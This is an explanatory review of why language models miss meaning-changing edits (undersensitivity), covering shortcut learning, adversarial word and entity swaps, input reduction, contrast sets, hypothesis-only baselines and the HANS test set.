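# Shortcut learning and simplicity bias as explanations of undersensitivity in language models

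## What does it mean for a language model to miss a change of meaning?

A language model is undersensitive when its input changes in a way that should change its answer, but the answer stays the same. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*. Their model, a version of Google's BERT trained to answer questions about short texts, read a passage about a Spanish attack on Fort Caroline, after which the Spanish renamed the fort San Mateo. When asked for Fort Caroline's new name, it answered "San Mateo" with 98% probability. The researchers then replaced Fort Caroline with Robert Oppenheimer in the question. The new question has no answer because the passage doesn't mention Oppenheimer, and the model's training had included thousands of unanswerable questions. It still answered "San Mateo", this time with 99% probability.

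The failure also occurs in models larger and newer than BERT. When Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, flipped a single quantifier (a word like "all" or "some") in programming tasks, only 54% of the solutions from six frontier models changed in response.

Researchers have offered three linked explanations. The model may base its output on a few words and ignore the rest. A cue it has already learned may weaken the training signal for other evidence, an effect called gradient starvation. Or neural networks may favour simple functions in general, which is known as simplicity bias. All three sound plausible once a failure has been found. People testing a model would most like to predict which changes of meaning it will ignore, but that is much harder.

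### The definition and its opposite

Write x for an input, x′ for an edited version of it and f for the model. Write o for an "oracle", an ideal judge who always gives the correct answer. The model is undersensitive to the edit when

o(x′) ≠ o(x) and f(x′) = f(x).

An edit that meets the condition on the left is a label-changing edit. In the Fort Caroline case, the correct answer changes from "San Mateo" to "no answer", but the model's answer does not change.

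Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, stated these two conditions for image classifiers. For text, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, add that the edit must come from a fixed set of allowed changes and that the model must have answered the original correctly. The second requirement ensures that keeping the same answer is an error, since a model that answers x wrongly could keep its answer and happen to be right about x′.

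A model can also get an edited question wrong without being undersensitive to the edit. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) reports that after edits that changed the answers to logic problems from the FOLIO dataset, every model tested except Qwen sometimes gave the original answer. Qwen's accuracy also dropped sharply, but its errors did not repeat the original answers, so it is more likely that the edited problems were hard for it. A drop in accuracy after an edit can therefore reflect undersensitivity, difficulty with the edited problems, or both, and only counting how often a model repeats its original answer can separate them.

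How strictly one reads "the same output" also matters. Jacobsen and colleagues distinguish a network whose final decision stays the same from one whose scores, or even internal activations, stay exactly the same. In the Oppenheimer example, only the final decision stayed the same. The probability moved by a point, so the new name had some effect on the computation.

Oversensitivity is the opposite error, in which the model changes its answer after an edit that should have made no difference.

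| | Model's answer stays | Model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer stays** | as it should be | oversensitivity |
| **Correct answer changes** | undersensitivity | a reaction, though the new answer may still be wrong |

A model can be both oversensitive and undersensitive on the same input. Chen and colleagues had a BERT model judge whether two Quora questions were duplicates. One asked for the difference between an analog and a digital system, the other for the main difference between digital and analog, and the model called them duplicates with 92.2% probability. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question changed the prediction to "non-duplicate". Replacing "difference" with "sameness" left the prediction at "duplicate" and raised its probability to 97.6%.

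Training a model to ignore changes that preserve meaning can make it more likely to miss changes that alter meaning. When Chen and colleagues trained BERT to withstand synonym swaps, the success rate of synonym attacks fell from 36% to 11%, but that of antonym attacks rose from 56% to 63%. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had reported the same kind of trade-off in image classifiers.

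Both errors persist in recent models. In *perturber* (2026), typing mistakes that a real user might make in a multiple-choice question turned correct answers into wrong ones, even though the answer options stayed byte-for-byte the same. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) tests for both errors on school mathematics problems in 11 languages. It changes a single number in a problem so that the old answer becomes wrong, and counts how often the model still gives that answer. It also rewords the problem while keeping every number, and counts how often the model is still right. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls the first type of check a sensitivity test and the second an invariance test.

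Judging whether a model has missed a change of meaning requires knowing whether the edit changes the correct answer, which depends on the task as well as the words. Chen and colleagues give the sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun". Changing "great" to "bad" changes the sentence's meaning. But if the task is to decide whether the sentence implies "we should have some outdoor activities", the answer is still yes, and a model that keeps that answer is correct.

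### Where the idea came from

The same failure has several names. Jia and Liang (2017) called it overstability in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Niu and Bansal (2018) paired it with the opposite error, over-sensitivity, in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, and sorted their edits into "Should-Change" and "Should-Not-Change". For example, a dialogue system should change its reply when a customer's "I want some coffee" becomes "I don't want some coffee". Jacobsen and colleagues called the failure excessive invariance, and Chen and colleagues called it obstinacy.

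These terms are nearly interchangeable, but Jia and Liang's use of "overstability" can be confusing. They added a sentence to the passage and left the question unchanged. In one example, the passage names John Elway as the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the added sentence says that Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model switches its answer to Jeff Dean although the correct answer is still John Elway. By the definition above this is oversensitivity, and Welbl and colleagues class it that way. Jia and Liang call it overstability because the model treats the distracting sentence as if it answered the question. Both descriptions are right because, as Jacobsen and colleagues point out, one input can be either kind of error depending on which original one compares it with. Here the error is oversensitivity if the original is the passage without the added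 sentence, and overstability if it is an imagined passage whose last sentence really did answer the question.

Jacobsen and colleagues gave an early demonstration with images. They built a classifier in which every step can be reversed, combined the class scores from one photograph with all the remaining internal values from another, and ran the network backwards. The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but received exactly the first one's scores for all 1,000 ImageNet categories. A related attack worked on an ordinary network that cannot run backwards. The researchers attributed much of the problem to the standard training loss, which does not reward a network for taking into account everything that makes an image belong to its class.

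### Training, tasks and cues

Models such as BERT learn in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to fill in hidden words in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the same network then learns from a smaller set of labelled examples of one task. For an example x with correct label y, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the model's probability for the correct label. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.69, and at 0.98 it is about 0.02. Gradient descent lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters in many small steps. Because the loss depends only on p(y | x), two models that reach 0.98 from different evidence have the same loss.

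Most of the evidence from the fine-tuning era comes from two tasks. One is reading comprehension, in which the model must answer a question about a passage. The SQuAD dataset has 107,785 such questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. SQuAD2.0 adds more than 43,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer, labeled "NoAnswer". Without that label, the correct output in the Robert Oppenheimer example would be unclear.

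In natural language inference, the model gets a premise and a hypothesis and must decide whether a person who accepted the premise would call the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) gives the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". A premise in which she walks the ox through a green field contradicts it. Changing the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara changes the label to entailment.

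A feature is any property of an input that a model could use to predict, such as the presence of a word or a grammatical relation. A cue is a feature that predicts the label in the training data, whether or not it determines the correct answer. Negation words are the standard example. Crowdworkers asked to write a hypothesis that contradicts a premise often just negate the premise, so "not" and "never" come to predict the contradiction label. Du, He and colleagues (2022) list other cues in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, such as the number of words that two texts share or the position of the answer in a passage.

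A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a cue and fails when the cue no longer predicts the correct answer. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues popularized the term in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which illustrates it with a toy network that learns to tell stars from moons. In training, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of the image, and moons in the other two corners. The network does very well on new images of the same sort, but no better than random guessing when the shapes can appear anywhere, because it learned to classify by location rather than shape. Both rules fit the training images, so those images could not show which one people intended.

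Geirhos and colleagues link shortcut learning to undersensitivity: "Using a certain set of features creates insensitivity towards other features." If someone erases a star and draws a moon in the same corner, a network that classifies shapes by their location should still classify the image as a star. Geirhos and colleagues extend the account to language, citing work in which BERT picked the right line of argument more often than chance by detecting the word "not".

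A model should ignore some cues that correlate with a label and use others, although the usual term, "spurious correlation", suggests it should ignore them all. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) observes that people often use the term without a formal definition. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, supply one based on two properties of a feature. Its necessity is the probability that the correct label would change if the feature were changed. Its sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature to an example that lacks it and has another label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review scores low on both, so a model should ignore it. The word "not" is often necessary to a contradiction but seldom sufficient for one, so a good model has to use it together with other evidence. Deleting "not" reveals little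 about whether a model relies on it alone, since a good model and a bad one will both change their answers. A better test is to keep "not" and change the words around it.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Explanations of undersensitivity by shortcuts tend not to distinguish three claims: that the model relies on a certain cue, that something in its training caused this reliance, and, most boldly, that this reliance can be used to predict which edits the model will ignore. Each claim needs its own evidence, and some of the evidence offered does not even show that the model relies on the cue.

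A model that does well on half the input is the usual sign of a cue in the data. Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned a RoBERTa model (a close relative of BERT) on hypotheses without their premises, and it labelled 70% of test examples correctly. This proves that the hypotheses give away the label, but not that a model which also sees the premise will ignore it. To test whether it does, they took examples that a model could solve without properly using the premise and rewrote the premise to change the label. The model trained on full inputs labelled 76% to 90% of the edited examples correctly for five of the six possible label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. They conclude that half-input results are "agnostic warning signs".

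In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) found that how often models miss a change depends on the dataset. They replaced one part of each input with the corresponding part of another, randomly chosen example and counted how often the prediction changed. On the inference dataset MNLI, where models given only the hypothesis do much better than guessing the most common label, models given the full input changed their predictions only 47% to 82% of the time. In SQuAD2.0, the question alone also reveals a lot about the correct answer, but models changed their predictions at least 97% of the time.

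Evidence that a model relies on a cue does not establish that training on data with that cue caused the reliance. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that current models rely on accidental links between sentence structure and subject area. It calls the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 speculative, because nobody outside the companies can confirm that these models were trained on the suspected data.

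Full knowledge of the training data would not show how much a model depends on a cue either. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI. The runs differed only in the random starting values of the final classifier and the order of the examples, as *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) notes. On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Other examples swapped subject and object, so that a doctor visited a lawyer in the premise and the lawyer visited the doctor in the hypothesis. The premise doesn't imply the hypothesis, but the worst model got none of these examples right and the best got 66.2%. The same cue was present in every run, but the models depended on it to very different degrees.

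At its simplest, the forecasting claim is that if a model used only a cue c, so that f(x) = g(c(x)) for some function g, it would ignore every edit that left c unchanged, even one that changed the meaning. A model that judged entailment purely by shared words would miss the swap of doctor and lawyer, since both sentences contain the same words. It would respond to a random new premise, which shares few words with the hypothesis. Elazar and colleagues concede that a model relying on word overlap could pass their own test almost perfectly and still fail HANS, a test set in which the hypothesis reuses the premise's words.

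Their SQuAD2.0 result shows the same gap. BERT nearly always reacted when a random passage replaced the right one, but the BERT model that Welbl and colleagues studied, fine-tuned on the same dataset, did not react when an edit put Robert Oppenheimer's name in the question. One can say afterwards that the model matched the word "renamed" and ignored the name. That rule would count as a prediction only if someone stated it before the edit and it also held for other questions.

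Real models rarely rely on only one cue, which makes their behavior harder to predict. Joshi and colleagues tested a RoBERTa model on two sets of examples, one from HANS and one from MNLI, where the premise and hypothesis share most of their words and the correct answer is not entailment. A model that equated overlap with entailment would fail on both sets, but this one got 56.2% right on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI. The HANS examples also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive voice or the use of "probably", so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than from reliance on word overlap.

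## How often have models missed such changes, and how is that measured?

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers reported that some models missed changes of meaning in up to 95% of the questions tested. Other tests from the same years gave far lower rates, largely because researchers chose the edits differently. Some deleted words, some swapped them by a fixed rule, some searched through thousands of swaps for one the model missed, and some wrote the edits by hand. All these models were built or fine-tuned for a single task, and their failure rates are not estimates for current systems.

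### Deleting words until the answer changes

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced a test they called input reduction. It begins with the model's answer y to an input x and gives each word xᵢ an importance score,

g(xᵢ | x) = p(y | x) − p(y | x without xᵢ),

which is how much probability the answer loses when that word goes. The procedure deletes the least important word, scores the remaining words again, and continues for as long as the answer stays the same. Computing every score exactly would take one run of the model per word, so the researchers estimated them all at once from the gradient. They also used beam search, which follows several partly reduced versions at each step (here up to five) instead of only one, to find the shortest version that still produced the answer.

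On average, SQuAD questions shrank from 11.5 words to 2.3, questions about images from 6.2 to 2.3, and hypotheses in SNLI, an inference dataset similar to MNLI, from 7.5 to 1.5. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The model still gave the correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

The model's accuracy can't fall in this test, because the procedure stops before the answer changes. So the researchers asked crowdworkers to do the same tasks with either the original or the reduced text. On SQuAD, the reduced text lowered the workers' F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, from 81 to 32. On image questions, it lowered their accuracy from 76% to 41%. The remaining words were mostly not ones that a person would have kept. When other workers compared each fragment with one of equal length made by random deletion,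 they preferred the fragment from input reduction only 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task.

The contrast with people is weaker on SNLI. Averaged over the three labels, the workers' accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, which is still above the 33% that guessing without reading the text would average. The fragments therefore carried some information about the label, which a model could legitimately use.

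Such tests are hard to interpret because the one-word question "did" has no correct answer, so a model that keeps its original answer is not clearly undersensitive. Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, made this explicit by defining "destructive" edits as those after which no label applies. One of their edits sorted the words of an MNLI hypothesis alphabetically, so that "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". Crowdworkers judged 94% of the sorted sentences incomprehensible, compared with 8% of unedited ones. A RoBERTa model kept its original prediction for 79% of the sorted hypotheses, with an average confidence of about 95%.

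Gupta and colleagues argue that a reliable model would pick a label at random here, with low confidence. It is reasonable to expect low confidence, but less clear that the label should be random, since the classifier has to return one of three labels and a person forced to guess might try to put the words back in order. The 79% figure shows that word order had little influence on the predictions, but it isn't an error rate.

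Feng and colleagues attribute the result to overconfidence, since ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be uncertain about fragments. When they fine-tuned the SQuAD model to be uncertain on reduced questions, the average length of the reduced questions rose from 2.3 words to 5.0 with no loss of accuracy. Some of the original result may therefore reflect unfamiliar input rather than a tendency to ignore words in normal questions.

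### Swapping words by a fixed rule

Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps the input closer to ordinary language. Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, studied a network that answers questions about images. For one photograph, it correctly answered "very" when asked how symmetrical the white bricks on a building were, and it gave the same answer when asked how spherical they were. To measure this more widely, the researchers replaced the subject of each question with one of ten fixed nouns, such as "childhood" or "copyrights", that usually had little influence on the network's answers. The network gave the same answer as before to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

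That test did not involve searching each question for a weak point, so its result is closer to an average than to a worst case. But the ten nouns were not a neutral choice, and many of the new questions make no sense. The network also kept 44% of its usual accuracy when given an empty question, so the image alone was enough for many of its answers.

Niu and Bansal made more natural edits to conversations from an Ubuntu technical support forum. They negated the first verb in each utterance, or replaced a word with its antonym, so that advice to install Ubuntu became advice to uninstall it. They checked whether the model's reply contained the same technical verbs and nouns as the reply a person had given to the unedited conversation. A model that is sensitive to the edit should score lower, because the human reply no longer fits. For one model, VHRED, the F1 score for verbs was 5.94 before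 the edits, 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after antonym replacement. Neither change was statistically significant, and a second model gave similar results.

Niu and Bansal conclude that both models ignored the edits. The F1 scores are weak evidence for this, since a score of about 6 out of 100 can't fall much, and an average can stay level while individual replies change, as they did here. Niu and Bansal also measured how similar the replies were before and after each edit, on a scale where 1 means no measured difference. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.69 after negation but only 0.58 after paraphrasing, which should not have affected the reply. By the same measure, both edits had changed the conversation itself equally little (0.96). VHRED thus reacted more to a change of wording than to a reversal of meaning, which is stronger evidence of a problem than the flat F1 scores.

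The researchers' clearest result comes from a task in which two bots, each with a private list, chat to find the one entry that both lists contain. The bots normally succeeded 94% of the time. When the researchers replaced every word in the chat except the names of entities with random words, the bots succeeded 95% of the time. One could have predicted the failures to notice such changes, because an edit that left the entities alone would make almost no difference to the bots' success in this task.

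### Searching for an edit that works

Welbl and colleagues found the Robert Oppenheimer question with an attack that tests many edits of each question and looks for one that the model misses.

1. Take a question to which the model gives an answer other than "NoAnswer", and record the answer's probability.
2. Replace a named entity with another of the same type, such as one place with another, or replace a word with another of the same part of speech. The replacements come from the Wikipedia paragraphs in the training set, which supplied on average 5,126 entities per type and 2,337 words per part of speech.
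3. Try up to η randomly chosen replacements and run the model on each edited question.
4. Stop if any edited question gives the original answer a higher probability than it had before. Otherwise keep the five most promising versions and edit them again, for up to ρ rounds.

A question counts as attackable if the search succeeds once. The search runs the model up to 5 · ρ · η times per question, which is 7,680 when ρ = 6 and η = 256.

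Requiring the probability to rise makes the test stricter than the definition of undersensitivity, because it excludes edits that leave the model's answer unchanged but lower its confidence. The test is also looser in one way, because the original answer need not be correct. The model's answer exactly matched the correct one for only 56% of the attackable questions.

The swaps were tested on BERT Large, the bigger of the two standard BERT models, fine-tuned on SQuAD2.0. Word swaps succeeded on more than 60% of questions with a single round of 32 candidates, and on 95% with a larger search. Entity swaps succeeded on 34% with the same small search and 54.7% with the largest search in the results table. A RoBERTa model did better, with entity swaps succeeding on 34.5% of questions in that largest search.

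These rates include every successful attack, even those that produced nonsense or left the correct answer unchanged. Welbl and colleagues therefore inspected 100 successful attacks of each kind.

| | Word swaps | Entity swaps |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions attacked successfully** | 95% | 54.7% |
| **Attacks that were sound questions with a changed answer** | 51% | 84% |
| **Attacks that were incoherent** | 24% | 5% |
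| **Attacks with a syntax error** | 10% | 6% |
| **Attacks that left the correct answer the same** | 15% | 5% |
| **Success rate × share of sound attacks** | about 48% | about 46% |

Word swaps succeed 95% of the time and entity swaps 54.7%, but only 51% of the word-swap attacks are sound, compared with 84% of the entity-swap attacks. Multiplying each success rate by the share of sound attacks gives about 48% for word swaps and 46% for entity swaps, so most of the apparent gap comes from bad questions.

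The adjusted rates are approximate. They could be too low, because the search stopped at the first successful attack on each question, and Welbl and colleagues note that a question often had several. If the attack they inspected was unsound, another might have been sound. Samples of 100 also leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points on the 51% and 7 on the 84%.

Whether to count incoherent attacks as model failures is a matter of judgment. One attack replaced "year" with "scorer" in "What year did the case go before the supreme court?", and the model became more confident in its original answer. SQuAD2.0 has a "NoAnswer" label, which is arguably the right response to such a question. Counting incoherent attacks as failures would raise the adjusted rate for word swaps from 48% to about 71%.

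On the older SQuAD1.1, entity swaps succeeded on 70% of questions with the small search, twice the rate for SQuAD2.0. Welbl and colleagues say this result is hard to interpret because SQuAD1.1 has no "NoAnswer" label.

### From worst cases to ordinary edits

A search measures how many questions have at least one successful edit, not how likely an ordinary edit is to succeed. With 32 candidate entity swaps per question, the search succeeded on 34% of questions. A randomly chosen swap could therefore succeed anywhere from about 1% of the time (0.34 / 32), if only one of the 32 worked on each of those questions, to 34% of the time, if all 32 did.

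Some other results from Welbl and colleagues suggest that BERT was sensitive to many changes. They searched the SQuAD2.0 training questions for ones that could replace a given question without changing BERT's answer, and rarely found any. One exception involved a passage about the Normans, where the model answered "Catholic orthodoxy" both when asked about their religion and when asked about a type of mathematical proof system. On the dataset's own unanswerable questions, which people had written or checked, the model correctly gave no answer 76% of the time.

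A worst-case search is the right method if someone might deliberately look for a model's weak points, or if a system must never miss a certain kind of change. Estimating how often a model will fail in everyday use requires a sample of the edits people actually make, which none of these studies had.

### Edits written by people

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed that experts write the edits by hand. A contrast set is a group of small variations on one test example, most of which change the correct answer. Its writers should know the dataset well, ideally because they built it, and should not look at any model's output while writing. Seeing a model's output would pull the edits towards that model's weaknesses, which a search deliberately targets.

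The researchers made contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a strong model on each. They measured accuracy on the edited examples and also consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every example right, including the original. The table gives five of the results, as accuracy or a similar score out of 100.

| Dataset | Model | Original test | Edited examples | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
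| **IMDb** (positive or negative film reviews) | BERT | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| **BoolQ** (yes/no questions) | RoBERTa | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| **Quoref** (tracking who or what a text refers to) | XLNet-QA | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| **DROP** (reasoning with numbers in a text) | MTMSN | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| **UD English** (sentence structure) | Biaffine + ELMo | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

Consistency is hard to compare across rows because a set with five edits is harder to get entirely right than a set with one. The edited examples were not much harder for people than the originals. When members of the team tested themselves on examples that others had written, their scores fell by 0.4 points on IMDb and by 6.8 on Quoref, the largest drop among the four datasets they checked.

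Two of these datasets, including IMDb, show more directly how often a model kept its answer. IMDb has only two labels and one edit per review, so if the edit reverses the label, a model that gets the original right and the edited review wrong must have given the same answer to both. Subtracting consistency from original accuracy (93.8 − 77.8) suggests that models kept their answer in this way in roughly 16% of pairs. That is about a third of the adjusted rates for the searches on SQuAD2.0, although the tasks and the ways of choosing edits both differ.

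Results were much worse on the sentence-structure test. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase beginning with "with" belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". The parser, a program that works out which words belong together, got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs. The same type of parser scores 95.7% on a standard test of sentence structure. Gardner and colleagues conclude that its output depended on the words "demanded talks with" and almost never on the rest of the phrase.

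Contrast sets can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, since nobody can write every possible edit of an example. They are also slow to make. Most of the edits took one to three minutes each, and those for sentence structure took 15. Gardner and colleagues doubted that a program could write the edits, because changing the correct answer on purpose usually requires a model that can already do the task. By 2025 this was less of an obstacle. For *Enhancing NLP Robustness and Generalization through LLM-Generated Contrast Sets* (2025), Google's Gemini model wrote 3,000 edited SNLI examples, and people checked a random 10% of them.

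The writers know what each edit is meant to test, so they can also sort the edits by type. On DROP, the model scored 67.5 on edits that added a step of reasoning but 47.3 on those that changed the order of events. Gardner and colleagues recommend assigning these categories before running the model, to avoid some of the problems with classifying the model's errors afterward.

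## Do models decide from a few words?

The parser's reliance on the words "demanded talks with" fits a simple account of undersensitivity. A few words predict the label well in the training data, so the model learns to rely on them and gives the other words little influence. It then misses changes in meaning that come from those other words.

### The account in numbers

The account is easiest to see in a linear bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order and gives each word a fixed weight. Its score is

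s = b + Σ wᵢ,

where b is a constant and the sum runs over the words present. Suppose a positive score means contradiction and a negative one entailment, leaving out the neutral label. The probability of contradiction is then 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ).

Here is an invented classifier that reads only the hypothesis. Its constant is −2, and its weights are 4 for "not", −0.1 for "outdoors", 0.1 for "indoors" and 0 for every other word. The premise is that some children are playing football in a field.

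| Hypothesis | Correct label | Score | Probability of contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The children are not outdoors** | contradiction | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| **The children are not indoors** | entailment | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| **The children are outdoors** | entailment | −2.1 | 0.11 |
| **The children are indoors** | contradiction | −1.9 | 0.13 |

Changing "not outdoors" to "not indoors" reverses the correct answer but moves the score by only 0.2. The classifier still predicts contradiction, and its confidence rises slightly, as BERT's did when "Robert Oppenheimer" replaced "Fort Caroline". The classifier gets two of these four examples wrong, but it could still do very well on training data in which most hypotheses with "not" were contradictions and most without it were entailments.

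An edit changes the score by the weights of the words it adds minus the weights of the words it removes. The prediction flips only if that change moves the score past zero. The account therefore predicts that the classifier will keep its answer after edits that leave the cue in place, even if they reverse the meaning, and change it too readily after edits that add or remove the cue, even if they preserve the meaning. For example, "The children are outdoors" and "The children are not indoors" mean much the same thing, but their scores are −2.1 and 2.1.

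This prediction assumes that one word dominates. If the score were 2 and depended on ten words, each with a weight of 0.4, removing any one of them would lower it only to 1.6. The classifier would then miss most small changes of meaning without overreacting to any of them.

### Hypotheses that give away the label

Models given only half of the input provide evidence that real datasets contain such cues. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a classifier on the words and word pairs of hypotheses, without their premises. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network. If hypotheses contained no clues to the label, neither model could do much better than always guessing the most common label. The table gives the percentage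 of labels each model predicted correctly.

| Test set | Most common label | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SNLI** | 34.3 | 67.0 | 69.0 |
| **MNLI, genres seen in training** | 35.4 | 53.9 | 55.5 |
| **MNLI, other genres** | 35.2 | 52.3 | 55.2 |

Gururangan and colleagues trace the cues to the habits of the crowdworkers, who had to write three hypotheses for every premise. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men. The worker dropped details for the entailment ("at least three people"), added a purpose for the neutral hypothesis ("to help provide for her family"), and used "not" for the contradiction. The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their sample entailment for a picture of two dogs in a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "outdoors" became SNLI's strongest sign of entailment. A classifier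 trained on SNLI would therefore give the word more weight than the invented classifier does. "Sleeping" signals contradiction because it rules out almost any activity in a photograph.

Hypotheses written by language models contain similar cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did better on other language models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models write hypotheses in some of the same ways. The old cues also persist. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), the top signs of contradiction for a hypothesis-only model were "not", "nobody", "no" and "never".

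A hypothesis can also give away its label without containing any telltale word. Poliak and colleagues tested a network that saw only the hypothesis on ten datasets, and on six it did better than always guessing the most common label. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that saw both sentences. Many hypotheses in that dataset were about whether something was sentient, so knowing that experts are sentient and campaigns are not helps to predict the label. On another, grammar was a clue. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as not entailed, only 20% were grammatical, compared with 88% of 50 that it correctly labelled as entailed.

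Gururangan and colleagues tested how much ordinary models gain from such cues by dividing the SNLI test set into "easy" examples, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers conclude that such models "rely heavily" on the cues. The gap is consistent with some reliance, but a model that made the same predictions as their classifier would have scored 0% on the hard examples, so the best model must also have used other evidence, most likely the premise.

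### A statistical test for cue words

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, give a test for whether a word's link to a label is too strong to be chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

Here n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three balanced labels. The denominator is the typical size of a random deviation.

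Poliak and colleagues counted 108 occurrences of "sleeping" in SNLI hypotheses, 88% of them in contradictions. The typical random deviation is √(1/3 × 2/3 / 108), or about 0.045, so

z ≈ (0.88 − 0.33) / 0.045 ≈ 12.

"Nobody" is more extreme. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) reports that 2,368 SNLI training examples containing the word are contradictions and only 13 are not, which gives a z of about 68. Testing many words at once will produce some large z values by chance, so Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold for SNLI's 28,000 words, which works out to a z of about 5.

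A weak cue can have a high z if the word is common. A word that occurs 20 times passes the threshold only if about 86% of its occurrences share a label, but a word that occurs 10,000 times passes at 35.7%, barely above chance. The two words with the highest z for the neutral label were "for" and "to".

Even these slight correlations seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave single-word inputs to an ALBERT model (a smaller relative of BERT), comparing the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 that had the lowest. On average, the high-z words gave their label a higher probability than the low-z words did, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The effects are modest, and the researchers warn that a model may treat a word differently in a full sentence.

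They also argue, more ambitiously, that no single word in a language-understanding task should reveal anything about the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in favourable film reviews, but it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. They call a task a competency problem if no word in it is informative on its own.

Real datasets depart from this ideal because people who write examples have preferences. In a simple model with two labels, a writer who thinks of an example that pairs a word with its less expected label discards it with probability r and starts again. The word then appears with its expected label in 1 / (2 − r) of cases, or 67% when r is 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share above 50% and makes the skew easier to detect, for a statistician and presumably for a neural network.

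The analysis may also explain the parser's failures. Gardner and colleagues applied their test to verb-preposition pairs in the parser's training data. Many of the pairs that also appeared in the contrast sets were near or above the threshold, so the parser could have learned to decide from the pair alone.

*Informativeness and Invariance* disputes Gardner and colleagues' ideal. It argues that completely uninformative words become "vanishingly rare" as a grammar grows, and that nobody can define a spurious cue without knowledge of the task. Gardner and colleagues themselves concede that using "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify reviews accurately. Their ideal is better read as a standard for testing comprehension than as a description of ordinary language.

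The test can also miss cues that depend on a combination of words, because it checks one word at a time. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes shortcuts made of two tokens (words or symbols), neither of which predicts the label on its own.

### Shared words instead of particular words

A model can also ignore meaning by checking whether two sentences share words, whatever the words are. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS to test for three rules of this kind. The last column counts the MNLI training examples that fit each rule and those that break it.

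| Rule | A premise entails any hypothesis that is... | Example where the rule fails | Fit / break |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lexical overlap** | made only of words in the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" → "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| **Subsequence** | an unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" → "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
| **Constituent** | a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" → "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

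HANS has 30,000 examples generated from templates. The rules give the right answer for half of them and the wrong answer for the rest. The researchers tested BERT and three older models, all trained on MNLI. The models were almost always right on the first half, but on the second half their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%.

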